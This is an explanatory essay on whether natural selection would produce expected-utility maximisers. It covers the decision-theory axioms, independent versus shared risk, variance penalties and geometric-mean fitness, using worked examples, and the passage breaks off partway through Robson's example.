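# Does Natural Selection for Fitness Imply That People Maximise Expected Utility?

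## What does it mean to say that evolution made people expected-utility maximisers?

Expected utility theory is the standard account in economics and decision theory of choice among options with uncertain outcomes. Each possible outcome has a utility, a number that represents how much the chooser values it. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. An agent who fits the theory always chooses the option with the highest expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its modern form in 1944.

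Under natural selection, inherited traits spread when their bearers leave more surviving offspring than others do. Some inherited traits are ways of choosing, and most choices an animal makes are risky. Since the 1980s, a number of economists, biologists and philosophers have therefore asked whether selection would have made animals, including human ancestors, choose in ways that fit expected utility theory.

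The philosopher of biology Okasha (2011), in *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk*, found that economists and evolutionary biologists had studied risky choice largely separately, although game theory had long since passed from one discipline to the other. Economists usually begin with abstract axioms about preference, judge them by their plausibility and work out what follows. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, call this approach "creationist" and prefer to ask which preferences could have outcompeted the alternatives.

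### Gambles, axioms and a theorem

In this literature, a gamble is a list of prizes with a probability for each, and the probabilities add up to one. A 50 per cent chance of $100 and otherwise nothing is a gamble, and $40 for certain also counts as one. A utility function assigns a number u(x) to every prize x, and the expected utility of a gamble with prizes x₁ to xₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ is p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

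Where do the numbers come from? Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived them from a person's preferences among gambles, on condition that the preferences obey four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
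- Independence: if A is preferred to B, then a gamble giving A with some probability and C otherwise is preferred to the same gamble with B in place of A.

They proved that for anyone who obeys all four axioms, there is a utility function such that the person prefers one gamble to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. Conversely, anyone who ranks gambles by expected utility obeys the axioms. The person's preferences determine the function except for its zero and unit, which can be chosen freely, as they can for temperature scales such as Celsius and Fahrenheit.

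For example, let $0 have utility 0 and $100 have utility 1. By continuity, there is some chance of $100 that a given person finds exactly as good as $40 for certain. Suppose it is 60 per cent, so $40 has a utility of 0.6. Now offer this person a choice between a 50 per cent chance of $100 and a 90 per cent chance of $40. By independence, we can replace the $40 in the second gamble with a 60 per cent chance of $100, since the person likes the two equally. The second gamble is then equivalent to a 54 per cent chance of $100 (0.9 × 0.6), which is better than a 50 per cent chance. Under the axioms, the person must choose it, even though it pays $36 on average and the first gamble pays $50. Someone who reported the same indifference but chose the first gamble would violate at least one of the axioms.

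Most of the controversy concerns independence. The French economist Maurice Allais attacked it in 1952, and experimenters have since found that people violate it systematically. Expected utility theory also needs this axiom for its distinctive claim that the value of a gamble is the probability-weighted sum of the values of its prizes. Gintis (2005), in *Behavioral Game Theory and Contemporary Economic Theory*, sets out a weaker theorem without it, in which an agent with complete and transitive preferences over a finite set of options behaves as if maximising some utility function. That function only ranks the options, and it need not value gambles by the probability-weighted sum. An evolutionary argument for consistent preferences therefore doesn't establish that people maximise expected utility.

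### Representation without calculation

The theorem concerns patterns of choice. An expected-utility maximiser is an agent that can be represented as always choosing the option with the highest expected utility, whether or not it calculates anything. Gintis points to the success of rational-choice models with animals such as fruit flies and spiders, though nobody supposes that these animals deliberate much.

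Some economists treat utility as more than a representation. Robson and Robalino adopt an existing classification in which utility may be representational (a device for describing behaviour), "substantive" (neural activity that drives choice) or hedonic (felt as pleasure). They defend the substantive view and, more tentatively, the hedonic one. The evolutionary argument for expected utility requires neither view, only that people choose as if they were maximising expected utility.

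The economist Hodgson (2025) argues in *Altruism and morality* that this modesty has a drawback. If utility is unobservable, one can find a utility function that fits any behaviour, so it is trivially true that evolved behaviour fits one. If a person takes an option worth $4 over one worth $5, for example, a defender of the theory can always reply that the person enjoys losing.

Hodgson is right that the axioms rule nothing out if a theorist may redescribe the prizes after seeing the choices. If the theorist fixes the prizes in advance, as sums of money, units of food or numbers of offspring, the axioms do rule out some choices, as in the example of the 50 and the 90 per cent gambles. So the claim that people maximise expected utility has content only if it specifies the prizes. This does not answer Hodgson's other complaint, that a function fitted to people's choices does not reveal why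 they make them.

### Risk aversion as a curve

The person in the example valued a 60 per cent chance of $100 at $40. The gamble pays $60 on average, so this person would rather have $60 for certain. Preferring a sure amount to a gamble with the same average is called risk aversion. On a graph of utility against money, the risk-averse person's curve rises steeply at first and then flattens. A straight line from $0 to $100 would put the utility of $40 at 0.4, but this person's curve puts it at 0.6. Such a curve is called concave, and an expected-utility maximiser is risk-averse exactly when their curve is concave. Someone with a straight line is indifferent to risk, and someone whose curve steepens seeks risk.

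The idea is much older than the axioms. In *Daniel Bernoulli (1738)*, the biologist Stearns (2000) retells Bernoulli's case of Caius, a Petersburg merchant with goods worth 10,000 rubles on a ship from Amsterdam. Five ships in a hundred sink on the route at that time of year, so the average loss is 500 rubles, but insurance costs 800. Bernoulli in effect let utility grow with the logarithm of wealth, a concave curve on which each extra ruble adds less than the one before. On that assumption, Caius should buy the insurance if his other wealth is below about 5,043 rubles and go without it if he is richer.

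Theorists disagree about what the curve means. Okasha repeats a story by the philosopher Bengt Hansson in which a professional gambler turns down a coin flip for three copies of a book or none, and takes one copy for certain. An expected-utility theorist calls the gambler risk-averse, because the flip offers one and a half copies on average. The gambler objects that the choice was made only because a second copy of the same book is useless. Orthodox theorists think this objection is confused, because they take the curve to describe preferences, not explain them. Allais thought that the worth of the prizes and the attitude to risk were separate things, and that the orthodox theory had room for only one.

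### Selection among types

Biologists use the word "choice" broadly, to cover any flexible behaviour, whether or not it involves thought. A fish that lays many small eggs when it could have laid a few large ones has made a choice in this sense, and so has a seed that waits for a better year to germinate.

A type is all the individuals that share an inherited way of choosing. Saying that selection favours a type means that its members leave more surviving offspring than others do, and that these offspring choose in the same way, so the type's share of the population grows. The simplest models leave out sex, so offspring are exact copies of their single parent. Fitness measures a type's success in this process. The simplest measure is expected offspring, the probability-weighted average number of surviving offspring that a choice produces.

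In Okasha's example, an animal can forage safely for 5 units of food or take a risk that brings 9 units or 1, with equal probability, depending on whether it has to flee a predator. Both options average 5 units. But food matters to selection only through offspring, and extra food may bring diminishing returns. If 1 unit of food supports one offspring, 5 units support four and 9 units support five, the safe option yields four expected offspring and the risky one three. The curve that relates food to offspring is concave, and it plays the same role in this calculation as the utility curve does in Bernoulli's. Stearns draws a more general parallel between economists, who relate wealth to utility, and biologists, who relate traits to fitness. In both cases, he argues, the curvature determines whether variation helps or hurts. He calls the analogy suggestive and does not claim that it is exact.

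Von Neumann and Morgenstern's definition of a gamble doesn't distinguish independent risk from shared risk, but the difference matters a great deal here. Suppose a type has 10,000 members, each with a 5 per cent chance of dying in a given year. If the danger is predation, and one animal's encounter with a predator has no bearing on another's, the risk is independent and about 500 die every year. If the danger is a winter harsh enough to kill them all, the risk is shared. In most years none die from it, but about once in twenty years they all do. Birch's review of Okasha's 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* compares independent risk to a separate coin toss for each organism, and shared risk to a single toss for the whole cohort. Economists call the two idiosyncratic and aggregate risk, and most real dangers lie somewhere in between.

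Each animal faces the same 5 per cent risk in both cases, so a list of prizes and probabilities would not distinguish them. But one danger causes the type a small, steady loss, while the other eventually drives it extinct.

### The argument in steps

With these pieces in place, the case for evolved expected-utility maximisers runs as follows.

1. Human ancestors faced gambles that affected how many offspring they left, and they partly inherited their ways of choosing among them.
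2. Selection favours the type whose choices produce the most expected offspring.
3. Evolved choices therefore rank gambles by expected offspring.
4. Expected offspring are linear in the probabilities: each outcome contributes its number of offspring multiplied by its probability. A ranking of this kind satisfies the four axioms, with offspring in the role of utility.
5. People today have inherited these ways of choosing, so human preferences satisfy the axioms too, and people are expected-utility maximisers.

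It follows mathematically that a linear ranking satisfies the axioms. Write V(A) for the expected offspring from gamble A. If an animal gets A with probability p and some other gamble C otherwise, its expected offspring are pV(A) + (1 − p)V(C). With B in place of A they are pV(B) + (1 − p)V(C). The contribution from C is the same in both, so the comparison depends only on V(A) and V(B), as independence requires. In the foraging example, suppose there is an even chance that a storm wipes out the year's offspring whichever way the animal forages. The expected number falls from four to two for the safe way and from three to one and a half for the other, so the safe way still ranks higher. Completeness and transitivity hold because numbers can always be put in order. Continuity holds because a weighted average of a high number and a low one can take any value between them.

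The same reasoning applies to any quantity that selection rewards, not only offspring, as long as the quantity is linear in probabilities. Arthur Robson's survey *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (2001) describes a 1986 model by Edi Karni and David Schmeidler in which an individual chooses a gamble in every period and dies if wealth runs out. Selection in this model rewards the probability of surviving to the end, which is also linear in probabilities, so expected utility follows.

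The other steps contain all the biology and nearly all the room for doubt. The phrase "evolution made people expected-utility maximisers" also conflates three different conclusions.

One claim is that selection favours a particular type, meaning that this type outgrows the others in a population with a given form of inheritance and given risks. Such a claim can be proved or disproved mathematically. In *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, Robson (1996) proves that in an environment that does not vary, the type that maximises expected offspring outgrows the others, and its choices among gambles over goods obey expected utility theory.

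To conclude that our ancestors actually chose in a particular way, we need more than a proof that natural selection would favour it. The favoured type must also have arisen by mutation and had enough generations, in stable enough conditions, to displace its rivals.

A conclusion about what people prefer now needs still further argument, because the evolutionary argument yields a ranking of gambles by offspring, while economists mostly study gambles over money. A person can obey all four axioms when choosing among investments and want no children, or want a large family and violate the independence axiom whenever they are offered a lottery. A defender of the argument therefore has to say what people want, why selection would have made them want it, and whether wanting it still produces the same pattern of choice.

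Gintis (2006) tried to supply part of that link in *Towards a Unity of the Human Behavioral Sciences*. He argues that organisms have needs, drives, pleasures and pains with genetic roots, which make up their preference function, and that they do not maximise fitness directly. In constant conditions, selection ensures that an animal which maximises this function comes close to maximising its fitness. Any evolved life form is therefore likely to have consistent preferences over some range of actions. But conditions are not constant, and Gintis concludes that researchers must demonstrate consistency case by case rather than assume it. The requirements he lists for consistency are transitivity and a version of continuity, but not independence.

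### Who has drawn the link, and who doubts it

William Cooper makes the most ambitious form of this claim. In *The Evolutionary Derivation of Inductive Logic (Part I)*, a chapter of *The Evolution of Reason* (2001), he offers a theorem that organisms with evolutionarily stable choice strategies (roughly, strategies that no rival type can displace) conform to Leonard Savage's postulates. Savage's version of expected utility theory derives a person's probabilities, as well as utilities, from choices. Cooper concludes that rationality in the decision theorist's sense is reducible to evolutionary theory. His proof holds under the conditions of what he calls Model 1. Robson, discussing a 1987 paper in which Cooper had already checked Savage's axioms in a biological setting, judged the result to be essentially a consequence of the law of large numbers, the rule that averages over many independent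 trials approach the expected value. In *How evolutionary biology challenges the classical theory of rational choice*, Cooper also called on evolutionary theory to provide a theory of rationality that applies more generally than the classical one.

Okasha names Cooper, Stearns, Gintis and the biologist H. Allen Orr as positing a link between evolution and expected utility. He accepts the analogy they start from, between the utility that a rational agent maximises and the fitness that selection is supposed to maximise, but thinks evolution has more in common with non-expected utility theories, in which the weight of an outcome in a decision may differ from its probability. Robson has supported both views, since his 1996 paper also shows that in a randomly varying environment selection favours a type that does not satisfy the expected utility theorem. Okasha concluded in 2011 that "no definitive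 answer emerges" on whether evolution will tend to produce creatures that maximise expected utility.

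## How does selection lead to expected utility when each individual runs its own risk?

Two animals can take the same gamble and raise different numbers of young, say three and one. The argument for evolved expected utility therefore needs a reason why a type's success should depend on its average number of offspring, whatever the luck of particular members. The law of large numbers provides that reason when the population is large and the risks are independent, because good and bad luck then average out across the type's members.

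### From one animal's luck to a type's growth

Suppose a type has N members that reproduce without sex. Member i leaves Xᵢ offspring, and each Xᵢ is an independent draw from the same distribution, with mean m. The next generation has X₁ + … + X_N members, so the type has multiplied by (X₁ + … + X_N)/N. Robson and Robalino point out that, by the strong law of large numbers, this ratio approaches m with probability 1 as N grows. A large type therefore multiplies by about the expected number of offspring per member, because good and bad luck cancel out across individuals.

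Suppose each member has an even chance of leaving one offspring or three, so m is 2. Ten such animals will average more than 2.2 offspring about 17 per cent of the time, a hundred about 2 per cent of the time, and 10,000 practically never.

Small differences between averages then compound. *Weber's Law and the Biological Evolution of Risk Preferences* (Sinn, 2003) proves this for a world without chance, which a large population under independent risk closely resembles. If type A multiplies by a in every generation and type B by a smaller number b, then after T generations the ratio of B to A is its starting value times (b/a)ᵀ. Since b/a is less than one, the ratio goes to zero, though this takes longer if B starts with far greater numbers.

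### Food as the prize, offspring as the utility

The gambles that animals face mostly pay out in food, territory or safety, and offspring come later. Let f(r) be the expected number of offspring of an animal that obtains r units of food. Luck now enters twice, once in how much food the animal finds and again in how many young it raises on that food. If both kinds of luck are independent across animals, both average out. A gamble that gives r₁ with probability p₁, r₂ with probability p₂ and so on up to rₖ then produces

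p₁f(r₁) + p₂f(r₂) + … + pₖf(rₖ)

expected offspring. This is the formula for expected utility, with f in the place of u. Selection favours the type whose food gambles score highest on it, so f plays the part of a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function.

Suppose f is the square root of food, and the forager again chooses between 5 units for certain and an even chance of 1 unit or 9. The safe option gives √5, or about 2.236, expected offspring. The gamble gives half of √1 plus half of √9, which is 2. The safe type therefore grows by a factor of about 1.118 relative to the gambling type in each generation. If the two types start in equal numbers, the safe type is about 9.3 times as numerous after 20 generations. If the safe type starts as one animal in a thousand, the two types are equally numerous after about 62 generations.

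An experimenter could recover f from the choices of the favoured type, just as von Neumann and Morgenstern recovered utility from a person's preferences. The experimenter could assign a utility of 0 to 1 unit of food and a utility of 1 to 9 units. The favoured type will be indifferent between 5 units for certain and a gamble that gives 9 units with a 61.8 per cent chance and 1 unit otherwise, because both yield 2.236 expected offspring. The utility of 5 units is therefore 0.618. The square root gives the same number when rescaled to equal 0 at 1 unit and 1 at 9 units, because √5 lies 61.8 per cent of the way from √1 to √9.

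This creature is risk-averse about food. It would prefer a little over 4 units for certain to a gamble that averages 5. But it is indifferent to risk in offspring, so it values two young for certain the same as an even chance of one or three. It is cautious about food only because each extra unit adds fewer offspring than the last. Okasha distinguishes these diminishing returns from another source of risk aversion, a penalty that selection sometimes imposes on variable reproduction itself. When risks are independent and the population is very large, only diminishing returns make the creature risk-averse.

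In this derivation, whether selection favours caution depends on how offspring vary with food. If offspring rise in proportion to food, the two options give the same expected number of offspring, and neither type gains on the other. If an animal needs at least 6 units to breed, the sure 5 units produce no offspring, and the type that gambles takes over. An expected-utility maximiser can have any of these curves. Biology determines which one, and the theorem requires only that the same curve apply to every gamble.

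### What the proof needs

The growth in the example is unrealistic. A hundred gamblers would have about 105 million descendants after 20 generations, and a hundred safe foragers about 977 million. Robson acknowledges that resources limit real populations. Such a limit doesn't affect the argument if it removes animals at random, since halving both types leaves the ratio between them at 9.3. It does matter if crowding hurts one type more than the other, or changes how much food an animal needs to raise its young, because then f itself changes as the population grows.

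Offspring must also inherit their parents' behaviour faithfully. Brennan and Lo (2011), in *The Origin of Behavior*, assume that offspring behave exactly as their parents did, and find that less successful behaviours disappear at exponential rates. But if 1 per cent of each type's offspring in the food example choose the other way, the safe type levels off at about 91 per cent of the population. If 10 per cent switch, it levels off at 61 per cent, and if offspring choose at random, the parents' success has no effect on the next generation's choices. Selection still favours the behaviour with more expected offspring, but a population with imperfect inheritance never consists entirely of expected-offspring maximisers.

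The environment has to stay the same for long enough. Sixty-two generations of square-root conditions will spread a preference for the sure 5 units, but if conditions then change so that animals need 6 units to breed, those with that preference will leave no offspring. Robson and Robalino show that when a signal announces each change, selection favours the type that responds to it and maximises expected offspring in the current conditions. They cite North American red squirrels, which bred 18 days earlier as spruce cones became more abundant. Such an animal still ranks gambles by expected utility at any one time, but its utility function varies with the conditions. An observer who pooled its choices from different years might find no single function that fitted them.

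Independence does the most work. Under shared risk, a larger population averages nothing out, and expected offspring no longer predicts which type takes over.

### Small populations and Gillespie's penalty

The remaining assumption is a large population, and the population geneticist John Gillespie worked out what happens without it. Under independent risk, a type's fitness is approximately

expected offspring − (variance in offspring)/N,

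where N is the size of the population. Variance measures how widely the numbers of offspring spread around their average.

The penalty arises because selection concerns a type's share of the population, and a lucky type increases the total as well as its own numbers. In a population of two animals, suppose one always leaves two offspring and the other leaves none or four with equal probability, so both average two. The risky animal's offspring make up either none of the next generation or four of its six members, an average share of one third. With a thousand animals of each kind, the risky ones would have close to 2,000 offspring in total, and their share would be very close to half.

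A type can therefore have the highest expected number of offspring and still be at a disadvantage. Suppose one type always leaves exactly one offspring, and another leaves three with probability 0.35 and otherwise none. The second type's average is 1.05 and its variance is about 2.05. In a population of 20, the penalty for variance is about 0.10, which lowers the second type's fitness to 0.95, below the first type's fitness of 1. In a population of 1,000, the penalty is only 0.002 and the second type has the advantage. The two types are equally fit in a population of about 41. Shpak, in *Evolution of Variance in Offspring Number*, draws the same general conclusion from Gillespie's model, that larger populations favour the type with the higher average and the higher variance.

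*Evolution of risk preference is determined by reproduction dynamics, life history* reports simulations in which a safe type and a risky type have equal average payoffs and each individual makes one decision in its lifetime. The safe type always receives a payoff of 10, and the risky type receives 5 or 15 with equal probability. The safe type took over in 53 to 56 per cent of runs, compared with the 50 per cent expected from chance alone. This percentage did not differ significantly between populations of 10 and populations of 1,000.

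The equations in *Analysis of diversity-dependent species evolution using concepts in population genetics*, which restates Gillespie's model, make that compatible with a penalty that shrinks as the population grows. They divide both the variance penalty and the random drift in the types' shares by population size. In a large population, the push towards the safe type is weaker, but so is the random drift that can overwhelm it. A difference in expected offspring does not shrink as the population grows, so it decides the outcome in a large population.

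Gillespie's term also invalidates the proof that a ranking by fitness satisfies the independence axiom, because the variance of a gamble depends on the square of its average and so is not linear in the probabilities. Strictly speaking, selection under independent risk therefore leads to expected utility only in the limit of a very large population. The term is tiny in a population of thousands, but in an isolated band of a few dozen it could outweigh a difference of several per cent in expected offspring.

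### Survival as the starting point

*Self-preservation as a foundation of rational behavior under risk* (Karni and Schmeidler, 1986) also reaches expected utility, but from different premises. It starts with an individual whose goal is to stay alive through a series of gambles over wealth.

An example shows how this goal generates a utility function. A bird has one night left to survive, and it will survive if its evening energy reserves exceed what it needs overnight. It needs 1 unit with probability 0.5, 3 units with probability 0.3 and 5 units with probability 0.2. Its chance of survival is therefore 50 per cent with 2 units in reserve, 80 per cent with 4 and 100 per cent with 6. These chances serve as the utilities of 2, 4 and 6 units. In the afternoon, the bird should prefer 4 units for certain to an even chance of 2 or 6, because the gamble gives it only a 75 per cent chance of survival.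 If it were sure to need 5 units, the utilities would be 0, 0 and 1, and the bird should gamble.

The same backward reasoning works with more periods. The utility of a given amount of wealth today is the best chance it gives of surviving to the end, so it also depends on later gambles.

In this derivation, Karni and Schmeidler obtain the independence axiom by assuming that the individual maximises a probability. This does not show that evolution would produce such an individual. Suppose one type always survives and leaves one offspring, while another survives to breed only 90 per cent of the time but then leaves two. Under independent risk, the second type's expected offspring are 1.8, and it quickly outnumbers the first. Sinn makes a related criticism of the idea that selection maximises the chance of survival. A whole population that runs a constant risk of extinction in every generation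 eventually dies out, however small the risk, so the types that last must avoid that risk altogether, and selection among them depends on how fast they grow. An individual that maximises its chance of survival and one that maximises its expected offspring both maximise expected utility, but they make different choices.

### Cooper's route to Savage's axioms

Animals are not told the probabilities of outcomes, so William Cooper took on the harder task of deriving Savage's axioms, which do not take probabilities as given. Karni, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2022), in *David Schmeidler's contributions to decision theory*, describe Savage's setting as a set of states of the world, one of which is the true state, and acts that assign a consequence to each state. The best-known axiom, the sure-thing principle, requires that when two acts have the same consequence unless some event occurs, the choice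 between them does not depend on what that shared consequence is.

The kind of case from which Cooper starts shows why selection would lead to expected utility. Miller (2009), in *Logic as the Outcome of an Evolutionary Process*, describes an asexual species that breeds once. Some members have shells, and others are exposed. Predators detect a proportion of each, and a detected animal either digs itself in or runs. Suppose predators detect half of the shelled animals, and kill a fifth of the detected animals if they dig and two fifths if they run. If the undetected half all survive, 90 per cent of the shelled animals survive when the detected ones dig, and 80 per cent when they run. If a disease killed the whole undetected half, the figures would be 40 and 30 per cent, and digging would still be ahead by the same margin. The sure-thing principle holds because the undetected animals fare the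 same whether the detected ones dig or run, so their survival cancels out of the comparison.

Cooper reads such a diagram of lives and deaths as a decision tree. In Miller's version, the same branches describe a smuggler who chooses between a speedboat and a dinghy, and then must play innocent or flee if the coastguards become suspicious. The proportions of animals become probabilities, and fitness becomes utility.

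Another of Savage's axioms fits biology less easily. It says that someone who would rather bet on one event than on another must do so whatever the prize. Without it, we could not infer from the bets which event the person thinks more likely. Karni and colleagues point out that the axiom requires the ranking of prizes to be the same in every state, whereas the choice between a fur coat and a short-sleeved shirt, for example, depends on the weather. Similarly, body fat adds most to an animal's offspring in a cold year, and a cool burrow adds most in a hot one. An animal that maximises expected offspring may therefore "bet" on cold when the prize is fat and on heat when the prize is a burrow, even if the two kinds of year are equally likely. So the axiom can fail when the consequences are goods like these, although it holds when they are offspring.

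Cooper's 1987 version allows for shared as well as independent risk, so it looks more general than the law of large numbers. But according to Robson, it also assumes that one type has the highest expected offspring in every environment. If that type averages 3 offspring to its rival's 2 in good years, and 1.2 to its rival's 1 in bad years, it gains ground every year, whatever the order and frequency of good and bad years. The assumption excludes the difficult case, in which one type does better in good years and the other in bad. Within these limits, Cooper does prove that the axioms hold rather than assuming them.

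Miller objects to a conjecture that Cooper builds on the theorem. Cooper conjectures that as life histories grew more complicated, selection favoured individuals who could analyse a decision as a whole, estimating probabilities and attaching fitness values to outcomes. Cooper concedes that such an adaptation would hardly seem a serious possibility if it had not already occurred in humans. Miller replies that it hasn't occurred, and that subjective probabilities play no important part in how animals or people decide. Miller thinks a sensible decision-maker guesses which action will turn out best and corrects the guess when it fails. Miller adds that real decisions take place in environments with few stable probabilities to estimate.

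The claim about reasoning is not part of the theorem. Cooper's *Appendix* (2001) to *The Evolution of Reason* defines a choice function by what an organism chooses, or would choose, from each set of acts, not by how it arrives at the choice. An organism that guessed and corrected its mistakes would satisfy the theorem if it made the right choices. The objection about unstable probabilities is more serious, because selection can tune choices to the odds only if the odds persist for many generations.

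### Robson's proof and the choices it covers

Unlike Karni and Schmeidler's proof, Robson's 1996 proof does not assume that individuals have a goal. It starts from types that reproduce at different rates, and it does not require a large initial population. Robson uses branching processes, which model the growth and extinction of family lines. Lines are more likely to die out when they are small. If every animal leaves three offspring or none with equal probability, the average is 1.5, yet a population founded by one animal has a 62 per cent chance of eventual extinction. With ten founders, the chance is below 1 per cent. Robson shows that if the risks are independent and the population escapes extinction, the type with the highest expected offspring prevails. Expected utility for gambles over goods then follows as in the food example.

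This establishes a ranking of gambles by their effect on offspring. In the simple version in Robson's 2001 survey, each type has one particular gamble, and no animal ever compares two gambles. The ranking therefore describes which types outgrow which. It also describes an animal's preferences only if the animal faces a range of choices and inherits a way of choosing that picks the better gamble each time. Even then, the animal need not care about offspring or know any probabilities, and it may pursue food for its own sake.

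The proof also does not show that the inherited way of choosing would obey the axioms outside the choices that shaped it. An animal might, for example, always take the option whose worst outcome is better. Offered 5 units of food for certain or an even chance of 1 or 9, it takes the 5 units, as the square-root maximiser does. If their ancestors faced only this choice, the two animals leave equally many offspring and selection cannot favour either rule. But the worst-outcome rule violates the continuity axiom, since no gamble between 1 and 9 units, however good the odds, is as good to this animal as a sure 5. If the sure option is 1.1 units instead of 5, the animal still takes it and can expect 1.05 offspring, while the square-root maximiser takes the gamble and can expect 2.

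## What does selection favour when one event strikes everybody?

Suppose that foragers raise one offspring for every unit of food. A safe type always finds 5 units, and a risky type finds 9 or 1 with equal probability. Both average five offspring, so if the risky foragers' outcomes are independent, the two types grow equally fast in a large population. Now suppose that a predator roams the whole area in some years and stays away in others, so that the risky foragers either all raise nine offspring each or all raise one each. Each of them still faces an even chance of 9 or 1. But they now share the same outcome in each generation, however many of them there are, so there are no lucky foragers to make up for the unlucky ones.

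### Growth over many generations

A good year multiplies the risky type by 9, and a bad year leaves it unchanged. Over ten generations with five good years and five bad ones, the risky type grows by a factor of 9⁵, or 59,049, whatever order the years come in. The safe type grows by a factor of 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, about 165 times as much. In the long run close to half the years are good, so the risky type grows by a factor of about 3 per generation and the safe type by 5.

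The geometric mean of n equally likely outcomes is the nth root of their product, so the geometric mean of 9 and 1 is 3. It measures growth when numbers multiply from one generation to the next. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. I. Variable environments and uncertain returns on investment*, gives an example of two families that both average two offspring per generation. An individual with two offspring who have two each ends up with four grandchildren, while an individual with three offspring who have one each ends up with three.

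The general result follows from taking logarithms. If a type multiplies by R₁ in the first generation, R₂ in the second and so on, the logarithm of its size after T generations is

log(starting size) + log R₁ + log R₂ + … + log R_T.

If the years are independent, the law of large numbers applies to this sum, and the average of the logarithms approaches the expected logarithm of R. The type with the highest expected logarithm, and so the highest geometric mean, has the highest long-run growth rate. Because one event strikes every animal, the law can average only over generations, whose values of R are multiplied together, and not over the animals within a generation as it does under independent risk.

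The expected number of descendants does not reflect this. After T generations it is 5ᵀ times the starting number for both types, because the expected value of a product of independent factors is the product of their expected values. For the risky type, though, much of that expected number comes from rare runs of good years. Ten good years in a row have a 1 in 1,024 chance of occurring, yet they account for 35 per cent of the expected population after ten generations. If both types start with equal numbers, the risky type has a 5.5 per cent chance of being ahead after ten generations and less than a one in a million chance after a hundred.

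Collins (2024), in *The psychological and genes' eye view of ergodicity economics*, used bets on money to simulate the same gap between the average and the typical result. Each of 10,000 simulated people started with $100 and bet on 100 coin tosses, gaining 50 per cent of their wealth on heads and losing 40 per cent on tails. Mean final wealth was $22,303, but the median was $0.52, and 86 per cent had lost money. A type whose members all face the same risk together is in the position of one of these people.

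Collins then turns the bet into a choice between one offspring for certain and an even chance of 1.5 or 0.6 (both figures are averages). If the coin is tossed separately for each animal, the gambling type grows by 5 per cent per generation, because a gene with copies in many bodies gets the average result of their gambles. If one toss decides the result for all of them, the type shrinks by about 5 per cent per generation.

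### The geometric-mean principle and its limits

Biologists often credit the principle to Richard Lewontin and Dan Cohen's 1969 paper on population growth in a randomly varying environment. Stearns found that others credit work from 1955, 1963 or 1967, and that Bernoulli had already valued risky fortunes by a geometric mean in 1738.

In 1977, Gillespie gave a version that separates the average from the variation. Under purely shared risk, a type's fitness is approximately

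expected offspring − (variance in offspring)/2.

The mean minus half the variance is a good approximation to the geometric mean only when the variance is small and the mean is close to one. If a type leaves 1.1 or 0.9 offspring with equal probability, the formula gives 0.995, which matches the true geometric mean to three decimal places. If it leaves 9 or 1 with equal probability, the variance is 16 and the formula gives minus 3, but the true figure is 3. A more general approximation, the mean minus the variance divided by twice the mean, gives 3.4.

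For independent risk, Gillespie's penalty was the variance divided by the size of the population. Frank explains that both penalties depend on how much the *average* success of a type's members varies, which in turn depends on the correlation between them. If they all do well or badly together, the correlation is 1 and the average varies as much as each member's success does. If their luck is unrelated, the average hardly varies in a large population. Correlations between these extremes give penalties in between.

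The correlation can change how an animal should divide its effort. In one of Frank's examples, one food source returns 1 unit on average and another returns 0.98. Each has a variance of 0.1, and the two vary independently. The number of offspring is proportional to the food obtained. If every member of the type experiences the same fluctuations, the best plan is to spend 60 per cent of the effort on the first source and 40 per cent on the second. Compared with using only the first source, this lowers the average from 1 to 0.992 but raises the geometric mean from 0.95 to about 0.966. If each animal experiences its own fluctuations and the population is large, the best plan is to put all the effort into the first source.

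Frank thinks the slogan "selection maximises geometric mean fitness" misleads as often as it helps, partly because it describes each type as if it grew alone. Animals compete for limited resources, and a common type competes mainly with itself. So when a common risky type has a good year, most of its extra young crowd out one another. A rare type's extra young mostly crowd out other types instead.

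In a single large population, the type with the lower geometric mean still usually disappears, despite the advantage of being rare. That advantage can save it if the population lives in many separate places, each with its own weather and its own limit on numbers. Suppose a risky type averages 1.02 offspring with a variance of 0.1, and a safe type always leaves exactly one. The risky type's geometric mean is about 0.97, so it would die out if selection always favoured the higher geometric mean. In a population divided this way, it instead settles at about a fifth of the total, by Frank's approximation.

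We also can't tell from the principle how long the takeover will take. Stearns cites a warning by the economist Paul Samuelson that risk-prone types can prosper for hundreds or thousands of generations when bad years are very rare. Suppose one type just replaces itself, while another grows by 1 per cent in ordinary years but loses all but one in a million of its members in a disaster that strikes once in a thousand generations. The second type has the lower geometric mean. Yet there is an even chance that no disaster comes in the first 692 generations, by which time the second type has grown nearly a thousandfold relative to the first. In a habitat with limited room, the cautious type could die out before a disaster gives it the advantage.

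### When both kinds of risk are present

A drought may halve the food supply for everybody and still leave some animals luckier than others. The biologist John McNamara (1995) and Robson (1996) gave a criterion that covers such mixtures. List the possible states of the environment, such as a wet year and a dry one. For each state s, let p(s) be its probability and let r(s) be the type's mean number of offspring in that state. In a large population with independent years, selection favours the type with the highest value of

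p(s₁) log r(s₁) + p(s₂) log r(s₂) + …

Within a state, the members' separate luck cancels out, so r(s) is an ordinary average. The state itself affects every member at once, so its effects don't cancel out. They multiply over generations, which is why the calculation averages the logarithm of r(s) across states.

Suppose each member of a type has an even chance of four or two offspring in a wet year, and an even chance of two or none in a dry year. The mean is 3 in wet years and 1 in dry years. If half the years are wet, the type grows by an average factor of √3, or about 1.73, per generation. Its overall average is two offspring, but a rival that averages 1.8 in every year will outgrow it.

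If the mean is the same in every state, the criterion reduces to expected offspring, as in the theorem for independent risk. If all the members of a type do equally well in any given state, it reduces to the expected logarithm of an individual's offspring. Okasha notes that the criterion also broadly agrees with Gillespie's formulas, since the logarithm is concave and so penalises variation between states.

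### Robson's example

Robson used the criterion to construct a choice in which the interests of the individual and the success of its type come apart:

- Option A: one coin toss gives everybody nine offspring or gives everybody one.
- Option B: each individual tosses its own coin and leaves 8.5 offspring on heads and one on tails.

For a single individual, A is better than B. The odds and the worse outcome are the same, and the better outcome is larger. A therefore stochastically dominates B, meaning that A gives at least as good a chance as B of reaching any given number of offspring, and a better chance for some numbers. Every expected-utility maximiser who prefers more offspring to fewer will choose A.

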